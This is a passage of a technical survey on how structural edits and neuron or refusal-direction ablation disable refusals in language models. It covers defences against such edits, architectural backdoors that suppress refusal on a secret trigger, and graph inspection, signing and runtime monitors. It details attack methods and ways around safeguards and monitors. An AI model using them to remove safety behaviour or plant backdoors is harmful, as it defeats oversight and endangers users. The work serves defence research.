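As in FlexiDepth, most of the effect arises while the model processes the prompt and generates the first token. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE answers that became harmful, 92 already differed from the original at the first token. Using fewer experts only for the prompt and the first token reproduced 91% of the increase in harmful answers in that model and 62% in OLMoE. Using fewer experts shifted the state of the last prompt token along the refusal direction, toward the harmless side. Moving the state back along that direction removed 97% of the increase that arose at the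 first token in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE, while moving it along random directions did not.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues propose a repair called SafeStart, which runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. On 889 new requests, harmful answers rose by 0.6 to 2.6 points with SafeStart, compared with 5.8 to 21.4 points without it. It kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed at moderate batch sizes. But it protects only the start of the answer, so a jailbreak that dictates the opening words can get around it. The operator can also switch it off.

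### Why refusal can fail before ability

Removing fixed layers from a dense model damages its maths ability before it weakens refusal, whereas trained token-by-token skipping weakens refusal and leaves maths ability mostly intact. No experiment has isolated the reason for this difference, so any explanation is an inference.

The most plausible explanation is that training a router protects whatever its loss measures. FlexiDepth's loss rewards good predictions on ordinary instructions, so the routers keep the layers those tokens need and the adapters make up for much of what the skipped layers did. Disguised harmful requests are rare or absent in such data, so losing the refusal barely raises the training loss. Fixed layer removal has no such protection, so the most fragile abilities, including long calculations, break first. Two of SafeDepth's ablations fit this explanation. Removing the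 adapters cut maths accuracy from 66.6% to 4.0%, and adding safety feedback in phase II reduced unsafe answers with almost no loss of maths accuracy.

Reducing the number of experts weakened refusal before accuracy in three models, which is a problem for this explanation because no training was involved. When a jailbreak has already brought a model close to answering, a small disturbance may be enough to end its refusal, while performance on maths problems may tolerate a larger one. But loss of accuracy does not reliably predict loss of refusal. A version of Qwen1.5-MoE compressed to 4-bit weights lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet its harmful answers fell by 8.5 points, so the kind of disturbance matters as well as its size. Training otherwise identical routers with and without harmful requests in the phase I data would test the first explanation directly.

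### Repairing experts instead of avoiding them

Safety training can change which experts a model uses. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that ordinary safety fine-tuning often trains the router to send harmful prompts to experts that already behave safely, while leaving the unsafe experts largely unchanged.

Their method, RASA, begins with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request. The model refuses one version and answers the other, which contains a jailbreak. For each expert, the researchers compute

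Δ = share of successful jailbreaks that activate it − share of refused prompts that activate it

An expert that runs for 40% of the jailbreaks and 10% of the refused prompts has a Δ of 0.30. RASA freezes the router and trains the experts with the highest Δ, about 10–15% of those in each layer, to refuse the jailbreak prompts. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route jailbreak prompts like the refused versions. The two steps alternate for three rounds.

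To test for the shortcut, the researchers recorded which experts the original OLMoE model used for jailbreak prompts, then forced the safety-trained models to use the same experts while processing the prompt. This lowered the share of harmless answers from at least 0.99 to between 0.54 and 0.61 for models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 1.00 to between 0.94 and 0.96 for models trained with RASA. The test changes which experts run without changing any weights, so it is a graph edit that RASA largely survives. However, the edit was smaller for RASA, because ordinary fine-tuning had shifted the routing five to nine times as far from the original. Some of the drop after ordinary fine-tuning could also come from forcing experts and routers to work in combinations they were not trained for.

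Other tests show that the repaired experts matter. Restoring their original weights reduced the share of harmless answers from 1.00 to 0.31, while restoring an equal number of random experts reduced it only to 0.92. Copying only the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 0.10 to 0.74. The researchers also designed an attack that searches for prompts that avoid the repaired experts. It succeeded 12% of the time against RASA and 60% against ordinary fine-tuning. However, RASA training on all three kinds of jailbreak raised Qwen3-30B's refusals of harmless prompts from 5% to 24%.

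Liang and colleagues designed RASA for attackers who can only write prompts. Someone who holds the weights can also disable experts, and concentrating the repair in a small share of them may leave that person fewer to disable. Concentration is useful when the developer wants to remove what the experts contain. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts, and its method lowered Qwen3.5's score on a test of hazardous biology from 83.2 to 32.4.

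Another option is to strengthen parts that run for every token. Many mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Llama 4, have shared experts that the router cannot skip. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) trained small additions to these experts on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. This reduced the success rate of attacks, which included jailbreaks, harmful fine-tuning and disabling neurons, by up to 60%. It lowered average capability by at most 1.4%. However, an owner who edits the graph can still remove the shared experts.

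## Training a model to refuse with parts of it missing

The owner of a model can detach a safety-trained router or remove a shared expert, so other defences change the model's ordinary weights. During safety training, the developer disables part of the model and trains the rest to refuse without it. If this works, an attacker cannot stop the refusals by removing one small part.

### The shared objective

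Several methods take this approach, and one formula roughly describes them. If θ stands for the weights, g for an edit and f(θ, g) for the edited model, training minimises

average over edits g of R(f(θ, g)) + λ × B(f(θ))

The first term is the expected safety loss, which is the average of R over edits that the developer chooses. R is high when a model answers harmful prompts. B is high when the unedited model's answers to harmless prompts get worse, and λ sets the weight on B.

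The eight-block model from the discussion of transplants shows why B is necessary. It refuses when its score is at least 7, so removing two blocks, worth 1 each, lowers the score from 8 to 6 and stops the refusals. Training could prevent this by making every block add more on harmful prompts. It could also lower the threshold to 6, but the intact model would then refuse any harmless prompt that scores 6, which B penalises.

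Researchers first dropped parts of networks during training for other reasons. In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016), Huang, Sun and colleagues trained image classifiers with

h' = h + b × F(h)

where b is randomly 0 or 1 for each layer at each training step. This made training faster and the full network more accurate. LayerDrop, which Fan, Grave and Joulin introduced in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019), drops transformer layers at random so that users can later remove some of them without retraining. *LayerShuffle* (2024) runs the layers of image-recognition transformers in a random order during training. The finished model then tolerates reordering, at some cost in accuracy. All three methods protect performance on the training task, so they would protect refusals only if the loss measured refusals.

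A low average loss can also hide a dangerous edit. Suppose R is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model refuses. One model refuses with a probability of 95% after 99 of 100 edits and 5% after the last one, so its average loss is 0.08. A second model refuses with a probability of 90% after every edit, so its average loss is 0.11. Minimizing the average loss favors the first model, even though an attacker who can find the last edit would succeed more often against it.

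### Training at random loop counts

Azizi and colleagues used random edits to repair looped models, which lose refusals when they run fewer loops. Standard safety training computes the loss from the model's state after the last loop. Random-depth training picks a loop count at random for each example and computes the loss from the state at that point. For Ouro-1.4B, which has four loops, the average loss is

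(L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄) / 4

where Lₖ is the loss after k loops. The harmless examples also use random loop counts, so both terms of the objective cover the edited models.

The researchers trained small add-on matrices, known as LoRA adapters, and left the original weights frozen. The training data consisted of 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, 600 general instructions and 600 maths problems with worked solutions. Without the maths problems, the model learned to answer everything in one line and its maths score fell for that reason alone. These are the results for Ouro-1.4B:

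| Loops | Safety training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None added | 0.887 | 0.150 | 0.737 | 0.783 |
| | Last loop only | 0.977 | 0.236 | 0.741 | 0.800 |
| | Random loop | 0.973 | 0.176 | 0.797 | 0.783 |
| 2 | None added | 0.716 | 0.151 | 0.565 | 0.700 |
| | Last loop only | 0.988 | 0.449 | 0.539 | 0.617 |
| | Random loop | 0.977 | 0.275 | 0.701 | 0.667 |
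| 1 | None added | 0.664 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.433 |
| | Last loop only | 0.983 | 0.865 | 0.118 | 0.317 |
| | Random loop | 0.984 | 0.585 | 0.399 | 0.300 |

Both kinds of training reduced harmful help at one loop from 0.270 to less than 0.01, but random-depth training led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts. After random-depth training, the one-loop model refused 0.585 of them, compared with 0.865 after standard training, and its refusal gap was 0.399 instead of 0.118.

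The difference held when Azizi and colleagues repeated both kinds of training with three random seeds. The one-loop refusal gap averaged 0.430 for random-depth training (range 0.371 to 0.520) and 0.066 for standard training (range 0.024 to 0.118). The table therefore shows the best result for standard training. It also shows the best full-depth maths score for random-depth training, whose three runs scored between 0.733 and 0.783. The lowest score is six problems out of 120 below the released model's, which could be chance, so there is no clear evidence that random-depth training reduces accuracy.

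At one loop, however, maths accuracy fell from 43.3% to 30.0%, and the model still refused more than half of the harmless prompts, so few operators would want to use it. The two-loop result matters more in practice. An operator who halves the computation would get a model that helps with 1.2% of harmful prompts instead of 23.6%, but refuses 27.5% of harmless ones instead of 15.1%.

The replication on Huginn-0125 is more mixed. The table compares the same two kinds of training at four loop counts.

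| Loops | Harmful compliance, last loop only | Harmful compliance, random loop | Refusal gap, last loop only | Refusal gap, random loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.570 | 0.532 |
| 8 | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.523 | 0.458 |
| 4 | 0.194 | 0.040 | 0.453 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.008 | −0.194 | 0.003 |

On Huginn, random-depth training kept harmful compliance at or below 0.040 at every loop count tested. It made the one-loop model more fluent, raising the share of coherent answers to harmful prompts from 0.119 to 0.962, but that model hardly distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. From four loops upwards, random-depth training produced a smaller refusal gap than standard training, probably because the model refused more harmless prompts. These results support the claim that random-depth training prevents harmful help, but not the claim that it preserves the model's ability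 to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The protection extended to disguised prompts absent from the training data. Under a jailbreak that asks Ouro-1.4B to play an immoral character, the highest harmful compliance at any loop count fell from 0.721 to 0.155 in one trained version and 0.233 in another. At full depth, refusals of harmless prompts in the same style rose from 0.134 to 0.538 in the first version and 0.376 in the second.

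### Removing the channels an attacker would remove

A looped model like Ouro offers only a few loop counts to train on. An attacker who can disable any neuron has far more options, so a developer has to choose which removals to train on. In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose the neurons that seem most important for safety. Each neuron is a channel in a feed-forward layer, and setting it to zero removes its contribution.

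The method first trains simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their channel activity, and selects the channels that point most strongly to harm. It then makes two copies of the model. One is the student, which it trains, and the other is a frozen teacher. Each training step uses one harmful prompt and one harmless prompt:

loss = 5 × refusal loss of the student with the channels off + 0.5 × divergence of the student from the teacher

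For the harmful prompt, the selected channels stay at zero during the first 50 tokens of the answer. A refusal that relies on them cannot reduce the loss, so the remaining channels and the attention parts have to learn to produce one. For the harmless prompt, both copies run with every channel on. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token probabilities. If the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the student gives both 0.5, the divergence is

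0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

The researchers used 600 pairs of prompts, and most training runs took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

They then attacked the finished models with public code that selects channels by a different rule. The code selected channels afresh for each model, so a defence could not succeed just by moving refusal from the original channels to another small group. The table gives the number of successful attacks on 313 harmful prompts.

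| Model | Undefended | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 137 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 260 | 151 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 183 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 56 | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 265 | 114 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 54 | 1 |
| Gemma-7B | 210 | 23 | 30 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 69 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80 | 270 | 36 |

SafeNeuron is an earlier defence that also identifies safety neurons, but it freezes them instead of switching them off. It then trains the other weights on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The frozen neurons still contribute to every answer and can keep producing the refusals, so training does less to make the rest of the model learn to refuse without them. This may explain why Mask2Shield did better on nine of the ten models.

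However, Ying and colleagues copied the SafeNeuron figures from its original paper and did not rerun the method. In the last row, the model appears much less safe with SafeNeuron than with no defence, so the two sets of tests may have differed. The comparison with the undefended models is more reliable because Ying and colleagues used the same attack and judge for both.

An experiment on three of the models isolated the effect of switching channels off. Each figure is again the number of successful attacks out of 313.

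| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All channels on | 220 | 120 | 225 |
| Random channels off | 209 | 103 | 217 |
| Selected channels off | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Selected channels off, no teacher | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Ordinary refusal training helped only a little in the two Qwen models, and training with an equal number of random channels switched off was hardly any better. LayerDrop-style training with random removals this small might therefore do little for refusal, since it would rarely remove the parts that matter. Removing a whole layer at random is far more disruptive, so this result does not show whether dropping layers would work.

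The last row confirms that the benign term is needed. Without the teacher, the models resisted the attack equally well, but refusal phrases appeared in 27 to 73 of their answers to 100 maths problems, compared with none when the teacher was used. Even with the teacher, Gemma-7B's maths accuracy fell from 33.2% to 26.5%.

Ying and colleagues call their attacker adaptive because it makes a new selection on the defended model, but it keeps the thresholds that worked on undefended ones. They tested a larger budget only on Llama-3.2-1B, one of the best-protected models. Removing the top 2% of channels gave 11 successful attacks. Removing 5% gave 18, but nearly a third of the answers were then invalid. At 10%, no answer was valid, although the judge still counted 16 attacks as successful. Larger budgets therefore destroyed this model's ability to write before they restored harmful help. This may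 not be true of Qwen2.5-14B, where the standard attack already succeeded 44 times.

The researchers also trained four other models and tested them against a second attack, which removes channels in several rounds. On one set of harmful prompts, the attack succeeded at most 6% of the time after the last round, compared with an average of about 96% without the defence. On StrongREJECT, which rates harmful help from 0 (none) to 1 (the most), the defended Gemma 2 model averaged 0.26 even before the attack, while the undefended one averaged 0.006. Other judges found almost no harmful answers from the defended model, so the high score may reflect something unusual in that model's refusals.

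### Removing neurons in stages

Mask2Shield switches off all its selected channels from the first training step. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) found in *Addition by Subtraction* that gradual removal works better. Their method ranks a model's safety neurons, freezes them all, and starts training with only the most important fifth removed. It removes another fifth after every 200 steps. By the end of training, all the safety neurons have been removed, and the method then restores them with their old values. The finished model should therefore have the original safety mechanism and a new one that can work without it.

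The training uses direct preference optimisation, which compares a safe answer with a harmful one:

loss = −log σ(β × (change in log-probability of the safe answer − change in log-probability of the harmful answer))

Both changes are relative to a frozen reference copy. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the comparison. At the start neither probability has changed, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the safe answer's log-probability rises by 2 and the harmful answer's falls by 3, a β of 0.1 gives a loss of −log σ(0.5), or 0.47. The training data include 1,000 such comparisons and, for at least some of the models, 1,000 harmless prompts where the helpful answer is preferred.

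Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran several attacks on four defended models. The first attack selects neurons again on the defended model, using the same method that selected the neurons for training. It runs in rounds and is scored on the most harmful answer to each prompt across all rounds. The table shows StrongREJECT scores before and after the defence.

| Model | Attack used to select neurons | Same attack, three times the budget | Second neuron attack | Ablating the refusal direction |
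|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

Tripling the budget increased the scores by 0.04 to 0.16. All of them remained well below those of the undefended models, but the scores of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-4B, which rose the most, more than doubled. The defence had little effect on how often the models refused harmless requests. They refused 1% to 4% of 100 harmless requests that sounded alarming, compared with 2% to 5% before. This test may make the method look better than it is, because the training data included other prompts from the same collection.

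In tests on Gemma-2-2B, the choice of neurons again mattered. The first attack scored 0.52 after training with nothing removed and 0.50 after training with random neurons removed. Removing all the safety neurons at once lowered the score to 0.38, and removing them gradually lowered it to 0.23. The researchers argue that removing them all at once leaves the model with too little refusal to build on, whereas gradual removal lets it learn each replacement while part of the old mechanism still works.

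### Removing a direction instead of neurons

An attacker can also ablate the refusal direction instead of removing neurons. DeepRefusal, the method of Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trains a model to refuse while this happens in random places. At layer l and token t, the state becomes

h' = h − Q × M × (h · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is the refusal direction. Q is 1 with probability p for each layer, and M is 1 with probability p for each token at that layer. Ablation happens only when both are 1, so with p = 0.5 it affects an average of a quarter of the positions. Of the methods compared here, this is the closest to a true average over many edits, because every training example gets a new random pattern.

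The training also includes prompts followed by the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which teaches the model to switch to a refusal after it has started to comply.

Xie and colleagues varied p on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested two attackers. One ablates the original model's refusal direction, and the other computes a new direction on the defended model. All results are percentages.

| p | Average share of positions ablated in training | Attack success, original direction | Attack success, new direction | Harmless prompts refused |
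|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

The row for p = 0.3 shows why a defence needs testing against an adaptive attacker. Training nearly stopped attacks that used the original direction, but an attacker who computed a new direction still succeeded 73.5% of the time. Training had probably moved refusal to another single direction instead of adding a second one that could produce refusals on its own. A higher p closed the gap between the two attacks, but the model refused more harmless prompts.

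The researchers chose p = 0.5. In their main tests, the attack with a new direction succeeded 0.2% of the time on Llama 3 and never on Gemma, but 36.9% of the time on Llama 2. The attack with the original direction never succeeded on Llama 2. General knowledge barely changed in any of the models, but Llama 3's maths accuracy fell from 75.4% to 72.4%, and its conversation quality score fell from 6.89 to 5.94.

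If training moves refusals to a new direction, a developer can find that direction too and train again. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) repeats this process. Each round finds a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, adds it to a list, and trains the model to refuse with every direction on the list ablated. If the first two directions correspond to the first two numbers of the state (3, 4, 5), ablating them leaves (0, 0, 5), so the refusal has to depend on the third number. A second loss, computed without ablation, keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

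Other researchers have found several refusal directions in ordinary models, but Coalson and Hong disabled refusal in four such models by ablating just one. Extra directions offer no protection if they work only in combination with the main one. After Coalson and Hong's training, the models had several directions that could each produce refusals independently. Most of the reported tests used adversarial prompts, which succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time across six types of attack. The models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average.

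### How far the protection carries over

The expected safety loss covers only the edits in the training distribution, so a low value doesn't guarantee resistance to other edits. The experiments give some evidence that models can resist them anyway. Addition by Subtraction removes only neurons during training, but it also made ablating the refusal direction much less effective in all four models. DeepRefusal ablates only a direction during training, but when Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested it on Llama-3-8B, it reduced the scores of the two neuron attacks from 0.81 to 0.25 and from 0.84 to 0.06. However, the defended model refused 48% of harmless prompts, so part of this protection may come from a general reluctance to answer.

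Protection against one attack does not reliably extend even to another of the same kind. Qwen-3-4B, defended with Addition by Subtraction, scored 0.13 against the neuron attack that guided its training and 0.44 against the other neuron attack. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found a larger difference for Circuit Breaker, a defence that disrupts a model's internal states when it begins to produce harmful content. Circuit Breaker held the first attack to 0.16 but left the second at 0.79, almost as high as without a defence, so a developer who tested only the first would have thought the defence worked.

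The table summarises which tests researchers have run on each defence.

| Defence | Removed during training | New selection on the defended model | A different kind of edit | Whole layers | Edit followed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-depth training | Later loops | No attacker, but many loop counts | No | Whole loops only | No |
| Mask2Shield | Selected channels | Yes, with unchanged settings | No | No | No |
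| Addition by Subtraction | Selected neurons, in stages | Yes, with up to three times the budget | Yes, the refusal direction | No | No |
| DeepRefusal | The refusal direction, at random places | Yes | Yes, neurons | No | No |

The table omits SafeNeuron because the main evidence here comes from figures that Ying and colleagues copied. Those figures include an attack that selects neurons again on the defended model, and it succeeded on 20 to 270 of 313 prompts.

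Only random-depth training has been tested against an edit to the order or number of layers, and the model had been trained on that same edit. None of the tests in the table removes, repeats or reorders individual layers of a defended model. Removing a layer from an ordinary model deletes thousands of channels and an attention part. The two neuron-based defences switch off only feed-forward channels in training, so they may leave refusals dependent on a few attention parts. This is a real possibility because Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, discussed earlier, found safety neurons mainly in attention. However, a model that has learned to refuse in several ways may tolerate the loss of a layer better than an ordinary one.

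A developer could apply the same objective to whole layers by training a model to refuse with random layers missing. There are 528 ways to remove one or two layers from a 32-layer model. Training on 1,200 harmful prompts twice, as Azizi and colleagues did, would cover each of these about four or five times. The same training would cover fewer than one in a million of the four billion possible subsets of layers. Most large removals ruin the model, so it makes sense to train on small ones first. But the poor results from random neurons suggest that a developer should also search for the layers whose removal weakens refusals most, and repeat the search as the model changes. Even after this training, it would be unclear whether the model still refuses when someone repeats or reorders layers.

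Fine-tuning is a more immediate gap. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude it from their threat model, as do Xie and colleagues. Ying and colleagues assume an attacker who does not retrain the model, and Azizi and colleagues consider only deployers who leave the weights unchanged. Yet anyone who can remove a neuron from an open-weight model can also fine-tune that model, and training can change the weights that store the new ways of refusing. An attacker could fine-tune the model first, or use an edit to weaken refusals and then remove the rest with a short round of training. The second route might take less compute than fine-tuning alone, but these studies did not measure it.

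A deployer could unintentionally do the same by healing a pruned model on data without safety examples, as in the experiments of Dhoka and colleagues. A defence that survives having layers removed could still fail during healing.

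## Malicious behaviour built into the graph, and how altered graphs are detected

The defences in the previous section store refusals in a model's weights, which further training can change. Behaviour built into the computation graph can survive such training, though the evidence comes mainly from attacks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase. Most backdoors are stored in the weights, but an architectural backdoor consists of operations added to the graph.

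### Backdoors that survive retraining

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, introduced the idea with image classifiers. Their trigger was a tiny checkerboard in the corner of a picture. They compared their backdoor with two that lie in the weights, taking the best of 50 trained models for each. On a standard set of pictures in ten classes, the model with the architectural backdoor classified 80.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 10.0%, the level of guessing, when the trigger was present. The two weight backdoors also worked, reducing accuracy to 10.1% and 19.6%.

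Only the architectural backdoor survived retraining. The researchers replaced all the weights with random numbers and trained the models to recognise celebrities' faces. The trigger no longer affected the models that had carried weight backdoors, but it still reduced the accuracy of the model with the architectural backdoor to chance. In one example, that model labelled every face shown with the trigger as Will Smith.

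*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (July 2025), reports figures from a later experiment by Langford and colleagues on ImageNet, a large image collection. After full re-initialisation and retraining on clean data, the architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a backdoor in the weights.

Retraining does not remove the malicious behaviour because it only adjusts weights, and the added operations have no trainable weights. The rest of the network could learn to cancel their effect, but only if the training examples included the trigger, since without it the operations cause no errors for training to reduce.

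The toy network from the first section declines a request when *a* ends above 5. Suppose someone adds a rule that subtracts 3 from *a* when the request contains a secret word. Normally *a* ends at 6 and the network declines, but with the secret word *a* ends at 3 and the network answers. If the word never occurs in the training data, the rule always subtracts 0 during training, which proceeds exactly as it would without the rule.

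Retraining can disable a backdoor even when it is built into the graph. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that if the added operations sometimes respond to ordinary pictures, the other weights can learn to compensate. They also ran an automated search for architectures with backdoors, but a few passes through new training data removed almost all of the backdoors it found.

### Backdoors in language models

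Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, added operations that suppress refusal when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose from 0% to 62% in Phi-3 mini and to 70% in Llama 3.2 3B. Response times rose by 1.2%, and a check of the original weights would not detect the added operations.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models that process both images and text. One backdoor made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse every ordinary question in two test sets when the trigger was present. Another made it judge every harmful image in two other sets to be harmless. The model's accuracy without the trigger did not change.

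The evidence that these backdoors survive retraining is weaker than it is for backdoors in image classifiers. Schulz and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. Briglia and colleagues point out that fine-tuning cannot change their trigger detector, which has no trainable parts. But in both studies, the response to the trigger relies on a direction in the residual stream of one trained model. Fine-tuning may leave that direction mostly intact, while a model retrained from random weights would probably represent refusal along a different direction. The 2022 backdoor avoided this problem because it only had to disrupt the classifier, not steer it to a chosen answer.

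### Why a safeguard built this way is easier to remove

A developer could use the same approach for protection. Schulz and colleagues suggest building in a vector that strengthens refusal, and added operations have made Qwen3-VL refuse. However, those refusals depended on a single fixed word. A safeguard has to recognise harmful requests in any wording, which requires a trained classifier. Even if the developer froze that classifier, fine-tuning the rest of the model could change the states it takes as input.

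The more serious problem is that anyone who can edit the graph can delete the added operations. If the rest of the model is standard, an attacker may not need to find them, because the same weights will run in an ordinary copy of the architecture.

A backdoor lasts because its victim does not know that it exists and has never seen the trigger. An attacker who wants to remove a safeguard knows what to look for, can activate the safeguard with any harmful request, and can tell immediately from the answer whether an edit has worked. The 96.2% figure therefore suggests that a built-in safeguard could survive a deployer's routine fine-tuning, but it is no evidence that the safeguard would resist an attacker.

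### Inspecting the graph

Users who download a model can check whether someone has altered it by inspecting the graph, comparing it with a published specification or checking a signature. Ancestry inference instead identifies the original model despite the changes. The table shows how well each method works when layers have been edited. The entries in the first three rows are inferred from how the methods work, because the experiments on them covered backdoors, not layer edits.

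| Method | Layers removed | Layers repeated | Layers reordered | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the graph | Visible, unless the editor zeroes the layer's output matrices instead | Visible | Visible, unless the editor swaps the layers' weights instead | Users who know the normal design |
| Comparing with a specification | Detectable if the comparison includes the weights | Detectable | Detectable if the comparison includes the weights | Users with a trusted reference |
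| Checking a signature | Detectable if the edit changes a signed file | Same | Same | Users and deployers |
| Inferring ancestry | Some methods still identify the original | One method identified expanded models, by a small margin | Should work if the method compares every pair of layers | Developers, auditors and hosting platforms |

People are bad at finding backdoors by inspection. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored version of the code for each of two models. The reviewers had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred, and none raised a security concern. Eight preferred the backdoored version of one model, and ten preferred the backdoored version of the other. The researchers then warned them about a possible backdoor, described how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One reviewer found one of the two backdoors, and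 several others flagged harmless code.

The group was small and mostly doctoral students, but the test was easier than a real audit because the reviewers already had the right files. Childress and colleagues report a somewhat better result from a study by Langford and colleagues, in which 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added operations. A missing or repeated layer should be easier to spot than a disguised backdoor because it changes the number of layers that run.

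According to Childress and colleagues, an automated scanner from the security company Protect AI checked 4.47 million model versions and flagged about 352,000 problems in 51,700 models. Some of these models contained branches that looked like backdoors, but no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested rejecting any design with a direct connection from input to output. This rule would be hard to apply to a transformer, because its identity path already makes such a connection by carrying each token's vector around every layer.

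Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. Briglia and colleagues measured how similar the states of neighbouring layers are on clean inputs, and flagged inputs that broke the pattern. Their monitor caught all 500 triggered inputs in Qwen3-VL and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. In BLIP, an image-retrieval model, it caught 92.4% and wrongly flagged 9.9%. If one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, even at the Qwen3-VL rates the monitor would raise about 260 false alarms for each triggered input it caught. It would also be poor at detecting removed or reordered layers, because those edits affect every input and a monitor calibrated on the edited model would treat the result as normal.

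Tools that search the weights cannot detect a backdoor that lies entirely in the graph and leaves the weights unchanged. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered the exact trigger in all 14 of its tests, but those tests used ordinary weight backdoors.

### Comparing and signing files

A graph is much easier to inspect when there is a trusted description of the original. Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep an accurate specification, so that software can list every operation that differs from it. The comparison must also cover the weights, because swapping two layers' weights reorders the layers without changing the graph's structure.

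A graph can change without tampering, because software that converts or speeds up a model often rewrites its graph. These tools can also introduce errors. Schulz and colleagues cite a test of one such tool on more than 500 models, in which about 9.2% of the optimisations caused a crash or an invalid model. A user therefore needs a specification of the converted graph, or a way to prove that the original and converted graphs compute the same function.

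Signing a model file lets users detect changes without a detailed comparison. The developer's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the file is the one the developer signed. Schulz and colleagues recommend signing the whole graph definition as well as the weights, publishing the hashes of trusted models in a shared registry, and checking them again at every deployment. ONNX, the file format they studied, has no such protection built in.

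A signature covering the weights, the configuration and the code would reveal any removed, repeated or reordered layer in those files. It would not show whether the edit was harmful, since verification would also fail after harmless compression or fine-tuning. Because the signature covers only files, an operator might be able to set the serving software to run fewer loops without changing anything that was signed. A remote customer would need something like hardware attestation to check what runs. A signature also identifies the signer, not whether the model is safe, so a malicious publisher can validly sign a model with a backdoor.

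### Inferring a model's ancestry

Someone who republishes an edited model can leave out the signature, but the weights may still show where the model came from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from separate random weights. Among 21 models with the same architecture, its exact tests identified all 69 related pairs. These tests fail if someone changes the architecture or shuffles the hidden units (the individual channels in the feed-forward parts).

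A second test handles both changes. In many models, two separate matrices feed each hidden unit. The test matches the units of two models using the activity from one matrix, then matches them again using the other. If the second model is a copy of the first with three units reordered as 3, 1, 2, both matchings will give that order. In unrelated models, the two matchings should agree only by chance. The researchers convert the level of agreement into a score that behaves like a p-value, the probability that independent models would show agreement at least this strong. The score was close to zero for every related pair they tested.

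Zhu and colleagues' test can also compare every layer of one model with every layer of another. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B became the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 models, so it works even after layers have been removed. It should also work after layers are reordered, since it does not assume that matching layers are in the same position. If a layer is repeated, both copies should match the same original. The test still detected that two models were related when the researchers replaced any one feed-forward part and retrained it from scratch, though detection would be harder if an attacker retrained all of them.

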